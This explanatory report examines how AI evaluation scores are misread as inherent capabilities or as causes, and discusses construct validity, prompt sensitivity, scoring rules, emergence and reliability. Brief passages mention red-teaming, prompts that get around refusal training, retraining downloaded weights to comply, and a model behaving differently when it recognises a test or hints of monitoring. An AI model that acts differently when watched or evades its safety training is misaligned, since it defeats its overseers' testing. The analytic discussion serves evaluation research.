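# Two Errors in Reading AI Evaluations: Mistaking Test Results for Inherent Capabilities, and Outcomes for Their Causes

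## What an evaluation observes and what people conclude from it

An AI evaluation is a test of how an artificial intelligence system behaves. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines the practice as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. Developers publish results when they release a product, legislators refer to evaluations in laws, and researchers use them to track progress. Much of this testing now involves large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

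An evaluation records what a system did on particular tasks on a particular occasion. People draw conclusions from that record about what the system will do on other tasks and why it behaved as it did on these, but the record seldom supports those conclusions by itself.

### How a task becomes a score

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) names the parts that evaluations have in common. GSM8K, a well-known test made up of short grade-school math word problems, shows how they fit together. An evaluator first chooses which version of which model to test, what tools it can use, and how much text it may produce. A template then puts each problem into a prompt, which may also include instructions about the form of the answer or a few worked examples. The model writes a reply, software extracts the final number, and a rule compares it with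 the correct one. Where a task has no single correct answer, a person or a second model judges the reply instead. Finally, a formula combines all the verdicts into one figure, usually the percentage of correct answers.

Evaluators make choices at each of these steps. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator because it wanted to test reasoning, and arithmetic errors could confuse the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends building such help into the test itself, since otherwise scores will differ with the set-up.

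In this report, the *model* is the trained network by itself. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and other software. The *harness* is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The *conditions* are everything about a test apart from the model, including the mix of tasks, the wording, the tools, the budget and the scoring rule.

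*Performance* is what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions, such as a runner's time over five kilometres on one windy Sunday. *Capability* is what a system can do, and it shows in how success varies with the demands of the task, as when the runner's pace drops over longer or steeper courses. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do, and it shows in how behaviour varies with incentives and cues. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in front of a camera but breaks it on an empty road can drive equally fast on both, so the difference in speed reflects a propensity. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) classes both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties, such as fragility, that consist in what would happen under certain conditions.

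### Two inferences and their missing premises

Suppose a developer reports a score of 70% on a mathematics test, and a reader concludes that the model has a corresponding level of mathematical capability. The developer observed how a system, in a harness, performed on one set of questions, but the reader has drawn a conclusion about the model without specifying any conditions. That conclusion follows only if several premises hold. The questions must represent the mathematics the reader has in mind. The result must stay much the same under a different wording, tool set, budget or scoring rule. And factors other than mathematics, such as an awkward answer format, must not have lowered or raised the score.

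The *first error* is to treat a result that depends on both the model and its test conditions as a property of the model alone. Sometimes the premises behind that conclusion are true and someone has checked them, which makes it reasonable. But readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether anyone has checked.

Voudouris and colleagues compare the usual way of evaluating AI to taking the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. The experimenter dips in whatever is available, including several glass tubes of unknown liquid, each with a single mark, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the experimenter reports a temperature of 62.5%. This figure rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on the choice of indicators, and it gives no basis for conclusions about tea hotter or colder than the cups already tried.

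The *second error* is to treat an observed outcome as if it showed, or were itself, the cause of that outcome. A typical example is concluding from a model's right answers that it reasoned its way to them. This assumes that no other process open to the system would have produced the same answers. Recall would have, if the questions or similar ones were in the training text. Bean and colleagues observe that, for many of the things people want to measure, how a system reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct, so even partly memorised answers can undermine the result. The error is easy to make with the word "reasoning" because it can mean both something a system can do and a process by which it might do it.

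### One multiplication test, read wrongly in two ways

The two errors often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a model is given 100 pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply. The harness provides no calculator, the scoring rule accepts only exact answers, and the model gets 96 right.

One reader has studied the model's workings and correctly understands that it carries out long multiplication step by step. She concludes that it multiplies with 96% accuracy. She is right about the cause but still commits the first error, because the 96% was measured on two-digit problems. Multiplying two two-digit numbers requires four single-digit products, while multiplying two six-digit numbers requires thirty-six. If the model's only mistakes are independent slips in those products, equally likely at each, then the same model using the same method has a 0.96⁹, or about 69%, chance of getting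 a six-digit problem right.

This mistake is easy to make with real benchmarks. Bean and colleagues mention tests that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its setters pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A score on those questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, which the language models of the time struggled with.

A second reader is more careful about scope. He writes that this model, without a calculator, correctly answered 96 of 100 two-digit multiplication problems under this prompt and scoring rule, and he claims nothing about longer numbers. He avoids the first error but makes the second when he adds that the model must have worked the products out, which is a guess. There are only 4,095 different pairs of two-digit numbers, ignoring order. Most of them could have appeared in the model's training text,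 and the model could have stored the products.

To correct their readings, she needs results on longer numbers, and he needs evidence that distinguishes calculation from recall, which a thousand more two-digit problems would not provide. Voudouris and colleagues point out more generally that an evaluator can find the level of difficulty at which a model begins to fail without being able to explain why it fails there.

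### What hangs on it for a buyer, a regulator and a safety researcher

A company choosing an AI product wants to know whether it will do the company's own work, while a regulator wants to know whether a system is safe. Burden and colleagues note that both speak of "capability evaluations", though they need to learn different things. For the company, the first error is mostly to assume that a model that does well on the test questions will do well on the job. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel discusses the 87% that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic offered the score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. One user might take it to mean that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework. Reuel doubts even Anthropic's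 reading, since the questions cover only three subjects and choosing an option need not involve reasoning. GPQA's creators built it for a different purpose, to study how people can supervise AI systems on questions that are hard to check.

Even a comparison between two products can mislead. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST researchers analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that on GPQA-Diamond, a version of the test that Reuel discusses, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who pays extra for the higher-scoring model may then be paying for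 a difference that depends on which questions the benchmark happened to include. Generalized accuracy also covers only questions like those in the benchmark. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. People might credit it with a doctor's expertise, although passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

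Regulators attach legal duties to a model's capabilities themselves. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" are supposed to identify. Article 55 then obliges the developers of such models to run evaluations that look for systemic risks. It therefore matters whether the evaluator tested the model alone or together with its safeguards. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass remains fragile, but a test of the glass and box together doesn't measure that fragility. Similarly, a chatbot whose filters block every dangerous reply may pass an evaluation that the same model would fail in another company's product without those filters. A regulator who reads the first result as a fact about the model mistakes the effect of the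 filters for a property of the model.

Safety researchers cannot directly test the conditions that matter most. They cannot ask a system to design a working virus or attack a power grid to see whether it would. They have to use safe tests to infer what it would do in dangerous situations, which requires knowing how its behaviour changes as conditions change. A single percentage does not show this. Much of their other evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people craft prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. A successful attempt proves that the behaviour is possible under that provocation, but it does not show whether the system would do the same unprovoked or what led it to act. The cause matters because rewriting the prompt may be enough if a line in it produced the behaviour, whereas a tendency left by training will produce the behaviour again under other prompts.

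These readers cannot rely on the evaluator to interpret the results for them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's guide to good practice for evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

### Construct validity and the review of 445 benchmarks

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone tested language models, because they cannot observe intelligence or extraversion directly either. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, illustrates the idea with online puzzle games that tell players they are smarter than most chief executives. Speed at sudoku can be observed, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Good construct validity would supply one of the premises missing from the first inference,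 that the tasks represent the capability in question. When the property is itself a process, as reasoning is, construct validity also requires evidence about how the answers were produced.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the research literature to find out how often benchmark makers attend to this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the titles and abstracts and cut the number to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how its makers scored the answers and what they claimed.

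Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The main text classes 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that there are many rival definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". The appendix instead lists slightly more contested cases (225) than agreed ones (203), so the finding is only precise enough to say "about half". The Oxford Internet Institute's press release reported this as half of the benchmarks lacking a clear definition, which is a stronger claim than the paper's figures support.

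To choose tasks, 12.3% of the articles relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning data that was easily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. In 17.1%, at least some tasks were randomly sampled from a defined range. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Slightly more than half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

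Some of these percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles and agreed 49% of the time on whether a definition was contested. Their answers on the sampling method overlapped by 38%, little better than chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024. The reviewers judged that the claims in 435 articles stayed within the scope of the articles' own definitions and that those in 18 did not (a few articles evidently received more than one answer). On this question, the two reviewers agreed 93% of the time. Benchmark makers rarely seem to claim more than they set out to measure. The weak points are the link between the tasks and the definition, and how later readers interpret the score.

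In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of them ranked the models, after dropping eight with unusable rankings. Benchmarks that test the same property should produce more similar rankings than benchmarks that test different properties. But rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Part of the similarity between reasoning and knowledge rankings may come from a general ability that raises scores on every benchmark, which the analysis did not control for.

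Their clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be following a stereotype or reasoning badly, so anyone who reads the wrong answer as proof of bias commits the second error. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model, so a regulator who sees the score improve between releases may be seeing better reasoning and no change in bias.

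## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

People treat a test score as evidence of something the model still has after the test. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a given occasion. For example, a tired English speaker may garble a sentence but still know the language.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the distinction to abilities of every kind. They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will misjudge some vases when he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the ability.

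Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) recount in *Just aware enough* how Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines in 2020. A machine may fail because something about the test kept it from showing its competence, or it may succeed without the competence the testers had in mind. Firestone concluded that a fair comparison between machines and other subjects has to allow for constraints specific to machines.

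A language model's test performance can differ widely from its capabilities. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, or asking for the steps as well as the answer, improves performance on many tasks without changing the network. Harding and Sharadin find it natural to say that the evaluator has found a better way to draw out an unchanged capability.

If that is right, a report of a capability should also hold when the mix of test questions changes. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates this with mazes. An evaluator could report the percentage of mazes a system solves, or the size of the largest maze it reliably solves. Suppose a system solves every maze up to twenty squares across and none that are larger. It will score 90% on a test in which nine mazes out of ten are small enough and 50% on a test in which half are, but its limit is twenty squares in both cases.

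### Fragility as a model for capability

Voudouris and colleagues class capabilities as dispositions and use the fragility of a wine glass as their model case. They adopt three claims that philosophers make about any disposition. A disposition has a *causal basis*, meaning that properties of the glass and of its surroundings together make it break. It is *graded*, since one material can be more fragile than another. It also allows *comparison*, even between objects that nobody has tested in the same circumstances.

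The causal basis of a language model's capability is its architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training), which combine with the problem in the prompt to produce an answer. If the chance of success changes when the problem changes and the model stays fixed, that is enough to show that such a basis exists.

Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of v given π and θ. Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving an exactly correct answer. π stands for the features of the context that affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits in a sum. θ stands for the relevant properties of the system, which the evaluator cannot observe and has to infer.

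The formula fits the earlier example of a model that multiplies two-digit numbers with 96% accuracy and makes only independent errors. θ is one number, the chance of getting a single-digit product right, and π is the number of digits in each factor, so p = θ^(π²). The 96% accuracy implies that θ is just under 0.99, so the same model would get about 85% of four-digit problems and 52% of eight-digit problems right.

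All three percentages describe the same capability. They also make it possible to compare models that took different tests. A second model that scored 60% on eight-digit problems would be better at multiplication than the first, even though its score would look much worse beside the first model's 96%.

Few real capabilities will follow such a simple formula. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models. But they insist that evaluators measure those features without looking at which problems the model fails. Otherwise, calling a problem difficult would just mean that the model often fails it, and the difficulty could not explain the failures.

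The same expression covers propensities, with incentives in π instead of demands. For a system's tendency to give advice that its rules forbid, the relevant features might be how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the need seems and whether the prompt hints at monitoring. These may change how likely the system is to write the advice, but they don't make it harder to write. Success usually becomes less likely as demands increase, whereas Voudouris and colleagues expect some propensities to follow less regular curves.

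Classifying a feature as a demand or an incentive is a hypothesis, and some features may be both. For example, a long appeal from a distressed user may make a model more inclined to help, but it also gives the model more text to process.

The difference between the two matters most when the behaviour never appears. Suppose a model gives no instructions for making a nerve agent under any prompt that evaluators can ethically try. The probability that it gives them is close to zero, but this could be because the model doesn't know the chemistry or because training has made it refuse. Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring the model on harmless tasks that share the demands of the dangerous one, and extrapolating from those results. They regard finding such tasks as the main scientific difficulty.

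### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin define capability by what happens when a model attempts a task. The idea goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who suggested early in the twentieth century that people are able to do whatever they would do if they chose to. In Harding and Sharadin's version, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its outputs on the relevant questions reliably succeed whenever an attempt at the task is the best explanation of them. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents could still meet this standard, because a refusal is not an attempt and does not count against it.

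The background conditions include everything outside the network, including the method of choosing words from its scores. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as doing the task. If Kevin sees only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his record is evidence of his ability to spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

The word "reliably" rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It could produce any correct answer, but nobody would credit it with many abilities. They set no minimum success rate, because the right one depends on the capability. For hate speech, even one situation in which a model produces it may be a concern.

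*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, treats a task as out of reach if the model's true success rate is below about 2.3%. That is the highest rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with failing the task 128 times in a row. To exclude lucky guesses, the paper counts a task as feasible only if the success rate is well above zero.

An average pass rate can hide how reliable a system is. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that can no longer do a task from one that still does it on some attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. If it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, its pass rate is 60%. It would also score 60% if it solved six tasks on three of the four attempts, three tasks on two attempts, and one task never. In the second case it can do nine of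 the tasks, but none reliably. Whether that makes it more capable than in the first case depends on how reliably a model must do a task to count as capable of it.

Success must also not be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model followed the instruction without adding the numbers. Kevin's success would also be a coincidence if he sorted vases by their condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

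Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do something, without claiming that it has intentions. If a model is trying to add, its output should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. Replacing 23 with 24 should produce a new answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second.

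Passing both parts does not show that the model adds, since a model that multiplied the two numbers would also pass. To rule that out, the evaluator needs a change that alters the result of one operation but not the other. For instance, changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 keeps the sum the same but changes the product. Harding and Sharadin say more generally that evaluators must look for cases where rival explanations predict different behaviour. They also admit that it may never be possible to distinguish some explanations by behaviour alone, and that an evaluator may then have to examine what happens inside the network.

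A more serious problem is that the test for trying can discard failures that should count. Harding and Sharadin's procedure assesses success only on outputs that qualify as attempts. But a model that is bad at addition may give a different wrong answer each time the wording changes, and so appear not to be trying. If an evaluator discards 60 wrong answers out of 100 for this reason, and 38 of the remaining 40 are right, the model succeeds on 95% of its "attempts" even though it answered only 38 of the 100 questions correctly. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by asking evaluators to set the test for trying in advance and by warning against strong claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

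The definition also requires success under *some* background conditions but doesn't specify who chooses them. When comparing two models, Harding and Sharadin would look for the conditions under which each does best, even if the prompts differ. Stanford's HELM project, which tested many language models in 2022, instead gave every model the same prompts, because its creators regarded prompts as part of how users behave. Both approaches are reasonable, and the choice of conditions depends on what the test is for. A chatbot customer can change the prompt but not the developer's filters, so a test for that customer should vary the prompts and keep the filters fixed. Someone worried about thieves copying the model's parameters would want to vary everything, since a thief could change any of the conditions.

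A prompt that contains the answers would make almost any model succeed, but this success doesn't show that the model has the capability. The model must be trying to do the task, and here it would only be copying the answers.

### Packed glasses, live wires and house keys

Philosophers have tested accounts like these against difficult cases for decades. On the simplest account, a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) collects several counterexamples to this view. One is a glass that would survive being struck because it is wrapped in packaging. The glass is still fragile, but the packaging *masks* its disposition to break.

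A content filter can mask a capability in the same way. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks it in that deployment. Voudouris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the boxed glass. They add that a hard enough shake can break the glass inside its box, so a safety evaluation may need to study both the model and the filtered system.

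In the reverse case, a block of concrete wired to explode when struck *mimics* fragility. Similarly, a model can seem to multiply perfectly because its harness passes every problem to a calculator. The success is real, but it belongs to the model and calculator together.

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1997 about *finkish* dispositions, which disappear in the circumstances that would reveal them. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but if a safety device cuts the current at the first touch, anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find it dead. Lewis's solution, roughly, was to ask what the wire would do if it kept the internal properties it has now. For a language model, this means keeping the parameters fixed. Ordinary prompts don't change the parameters, so a finkish capability would need something like a provider that swaps in a different model whenever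 a request looks suspicious. A model that behaves differently because it recognises a test has not lost any capability; it is responding to a cue, which is a matter of propensity.

The opposite case is more common in AI evaluation. A dead wire could have a device that turns the current on when someone touches it. Similarly, evaluators sometimes *fine-tune* a model, or train it a little further, to find out whether it can do a task. If the tuned model succeeds, the extra training may have drawn out a capability the model already had or created a new one. Harding and Sharadin treat the model before and after tuning as two models. They take success after very little tuning as indirect evidence that the original could already do the task, and suggest measuring how hard the capability was to elicit by the amount of computing required.

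Some dispositions depend on things outside the object. Vetter and Jaster credit the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick with showing this in 2003. A house key has the power to open a particular front door. When a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although nothing about the key has changed. This is a problem for Voudouris and colleagues, who define dispositions as intrinsic features of a system.

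Claims about AI often resemble the claim about the key. A model that can break into a certain company's network may no longer be able to once the company repairs the flaw. Voudouris and colleagues discuss trials in which people use an AI system to attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer. They argue that the outcome depends even more on the people than on the system. The remedy is to include the kind of target in the description. A model can still find flaws of a certain kind after one company has fixed its network, just as a key still fits locks of a certain pattern after one householder has replaced hers.

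### Vetter's doubts about abilities

Even if capabilities are dispositions, they may not be what people ordinarily call abilities. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, points out that many dispositions are not abilities, such as a person's disposition to get angry when provoked. Philosophers who want to equate abilities with dispositions therefore have to say which dispositions qualify. They usually propose that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries to. Vetter objects that people exercise many abilities without trying. For example, a cyclist on a wet road shifts her weight to keep from falling before she has time to decide to. People cannot do some things by trying, such as playing absent-mindedly with their jewellery.

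These examples are weaker objections to Harding and Sharadin's account. Their notion of trying requires only that a certain goal best explains the behaviour, and the goal of staying upright explains the cyclist's movements well enough.

Vetter and Jaster describe another case, which is harder for dispositional accounts of abilities. Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm, but it is still true that she would raise it if she tried, because she could only try if she were awake. The mechanism that moves her arm may also be intact. A disposition can persist when nothing can trigger it, but Vetter and Jaster argue that to have an ability, in one important sense, an agent must be able to start the action. They conclude that no dispositional account will succeed. Vetter also rejects the main alternative, which treats an ability as a disposition to succeed at whatever one does.

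Harding and Sharadin recognise that a model could be in Betty's position. Developers train models on human judgements of their answers, which makes harmful attempts much rarer. Suppose this training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would produce hate speech if it tried. One repair is to require that some course of action leading to the result be practically available to the model. In practice, certain prompts get around the training, and further tuning easily undoes it.

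Vetter's argument is about what people mean by "ability", and it does not show that the underlying mechanism is absent or impossible to measure. A regulator deciding whether a company may publish a model's parameters needs to know about that mechanism, because anyone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to comply. A company that offers the model only through its own website may care more about whether any user can trigger the mechanism. The regulator and the company can report different findings about the same model and disagree, at most, about the meaning of "ability".

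### In what sense a capability is inherent

A capability can be inherent in a model the way fragility is inherent in a glass. Such a capability depends on properties that the model keeps between tests and that a change of prompt does not alter. The multiplier's accuracy on single-digit products is inherent in this sense, but its 96% accuracy on two-digit problems is not, and treating that figure as inherent is the first error.

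Describing an inherent capability still involves mentioning conditions, just as describing how fragile a glass is involves mentioning a force. This applies even to measures whose names suggest otherwise. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, defines a model's "intrinsic capability" on a task as its success rate when the evaluator gives it correct answers to the steps the task depends on. The paper calls the success rate without this help "natural capability", and the success rate with false answers "resilience capability". A model can have three different success rates on one task, one for each condition.

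Calling a capability inherent also requires saying what it is inherent in. Harding and Sharadin think the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention. They consider it reasonable to count anything that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model, and they think software that links many calls to a model in complex ways may amount to a new model. Voudouris and colleagues also see no single correct choice of boundary, but they think evaluators should state which one they have chosen.

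A base model and a chatbot built from it are different systems, so the model can have a capability, such as writing malicious code, that the chatbot lacks because of its filters.

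## How test conditions shape a score

The filters around a chatbot are one of many conditions that can change a result while the model stays the same. Others include the mix of tasks, the wording, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the harness, and these sometimes change which of two models ranks higher.

### The mix of tasks

Suppose model X solves 95% of two-step problems and 35% of six-step problems, while model Y solves 80% and 60%. On a test of 80 two-step problems and 20 six-step ones, X gets 83 right (76 two-step and 7 six-step) and Y gets 76 (64 and 12). On a test of 20 two-step problems and 80 six-step ones, Y leads by 64 to 47. The models are the same in both tests, but the test designer's choice of mix determines which one scores higher. They tie when 62.5% of the problems are two-step, and X leads when the share is higher.

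Someone who sees only the first test may conclude that X is better at mathematics, and someone who sees only the second may conclude the opposite. Both would be making the first error. The success rates by length don't conflict, and a buyer who knows them can calculate the average for her own mix of problems, though she couldn't work out X's rates of 95% and 35% from its score of 83 alone.

The mix of tasks matters just as much in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Working on their own, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs a finished model. If those rates held elsewhere, a team that gave its agents 80% monitoring tasks and split the rest evenly between the other two kinds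 would have a 69% success rate. With 80% code-writing tasks and the rest again split evenly, the same agents would succeed 31% of the time.

In a robotics benchmark from November 2026, nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse and that none got any laundry into the washing machine. If the benchmark had included more warehouse tasks and fewer laundry tasks, every model would have appeared better at controlling the robot.

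### Wording, and how much of its effect comes from the marking

Researchers noticed early that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples before each question. The prompt's format, the choice of examples and even their order could move accuracy from near chance to near the best results at the time.

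In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the spacing, capitalization and separators in prompts. LLaMA-2-13B's score differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of the instructions, and found that the paraphrase affected both the models' scores and their relative performance.

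These effects are more troublesome than ordinary measurement noise. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, observe that most evaluations treat a score as the model's true level plus random error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. They propose a more realistic formula for the result on question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's capability on that question and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts from the wording, s(xᵢ), from settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, r(h), and from the surrounding context, g(c). If a template lowers a model's score by six points, asking ten thousand more questions in the same template will reduce the random error but won't remove the six-point shift.

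Averaging over many phrasings of each question would help if the phrasings that raise the score and those that lower it balance out, as Jo and Wilson explicitly assume. But benchmark makers usually write only one phrasing per question. Someone also has to decide which phrasings are natural enough to include, and a different choice could give a different average.

In 2025 Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt templates comes from crude marking. Many benchmarks extract the answer with a rigid rule, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options without letting it write a reply. Suppose a model picks the right option on 90 of 100 questions under each of two templates, but under the second it writes a third of its right answers in a form that the marking script can't read. It scores 90 under the first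 template and 60 under the second, although it picked the right option equally often.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. When a language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, scores varied much less between templates and the rankings agreed more closely. This is good evidence that not every swing in scores reflects shaky knowledge. Wording may still matter, because some variation remained and judging models also make mistakes. Reading a single score as a property of the model is a mistake whether the template or the scoring script caused the variation. Requiring a particular answer format is an auxiliary demand, and such demands matter most when a model fails.

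### The scoring rule and "emergent" abilities

Even with perfect marking, an evaluator has to decide what earns credit. The winning model in the robotics benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 with credit for unfinished work, but Laurente-Ticong reports that it completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. The number of completed attempts matters more to someone who needs the task finished, such as getting the dishes into the rack.

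The best-known dispute about scoring rules began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then improved sharply. If abilities appear this way, people can infer little from a small model's failures about what the next model will do.

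Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule could produce the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, so its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. For five models with p at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the rates of fully correct answers are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a test of 100 sums, each of the first two models would probably get none right and the last would get about 35, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the scores would rise in a straight line.

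They supported this with three kinds of evidence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exact match. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement became smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in vision models' abilities by choosing scoring rules that were harsh enough.

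Jason Wei answered that exact match is often the right scoring rule. Someone who asks for a sum may have no use for a number with nine of its ten digits correct. This is a fair point about usefulness, but Schaeffer and colleagues could accept it, since a smooth improvement in digit accuracy can still produce a steep rise in usable answers.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by how well they predict text, which is what training improves, and finds that performance on some tasks stays at chance until prediction reaches a certain quality. The pattern persisted under smooth scoring rules. So although the choice of rule can create a jump, and probably did in many of the original cases, it doesn't account for all of them. Either way, a claim that an ability emerges at a certain model size is incomplete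 without the scoring rule.

### Attempts, effort and reliability

Allowing more attempts raises a score, and the size of the gain depends on how the model's failures are spread across tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, it would have solved 96% within four, so it must have failed some tasks almost every time. Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so within four attempts it solved nearly every task it had missed at first.

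The number of attempts a score should allow depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked may care only about success within four attempts, or forty. A hospital that acts on the first answer needs the success rate for a single attempt.

Developers also choose how much computing a model may use on each attempt. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the highest each model reached at any level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Picking the best of several results tends to raise the score slightly by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% at each of five levels, and it takes a separate 100-question test at each, the best of the five scores will average about 56%.

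The required level of reliability can change a result far more than this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's performance as a *time horizon*. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works.

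On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. The first figure is more than ten times the second, though the model and tasks are the same. On a curve that fits both figures, each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the horizon would be about seven minutes at 90% and about seven seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

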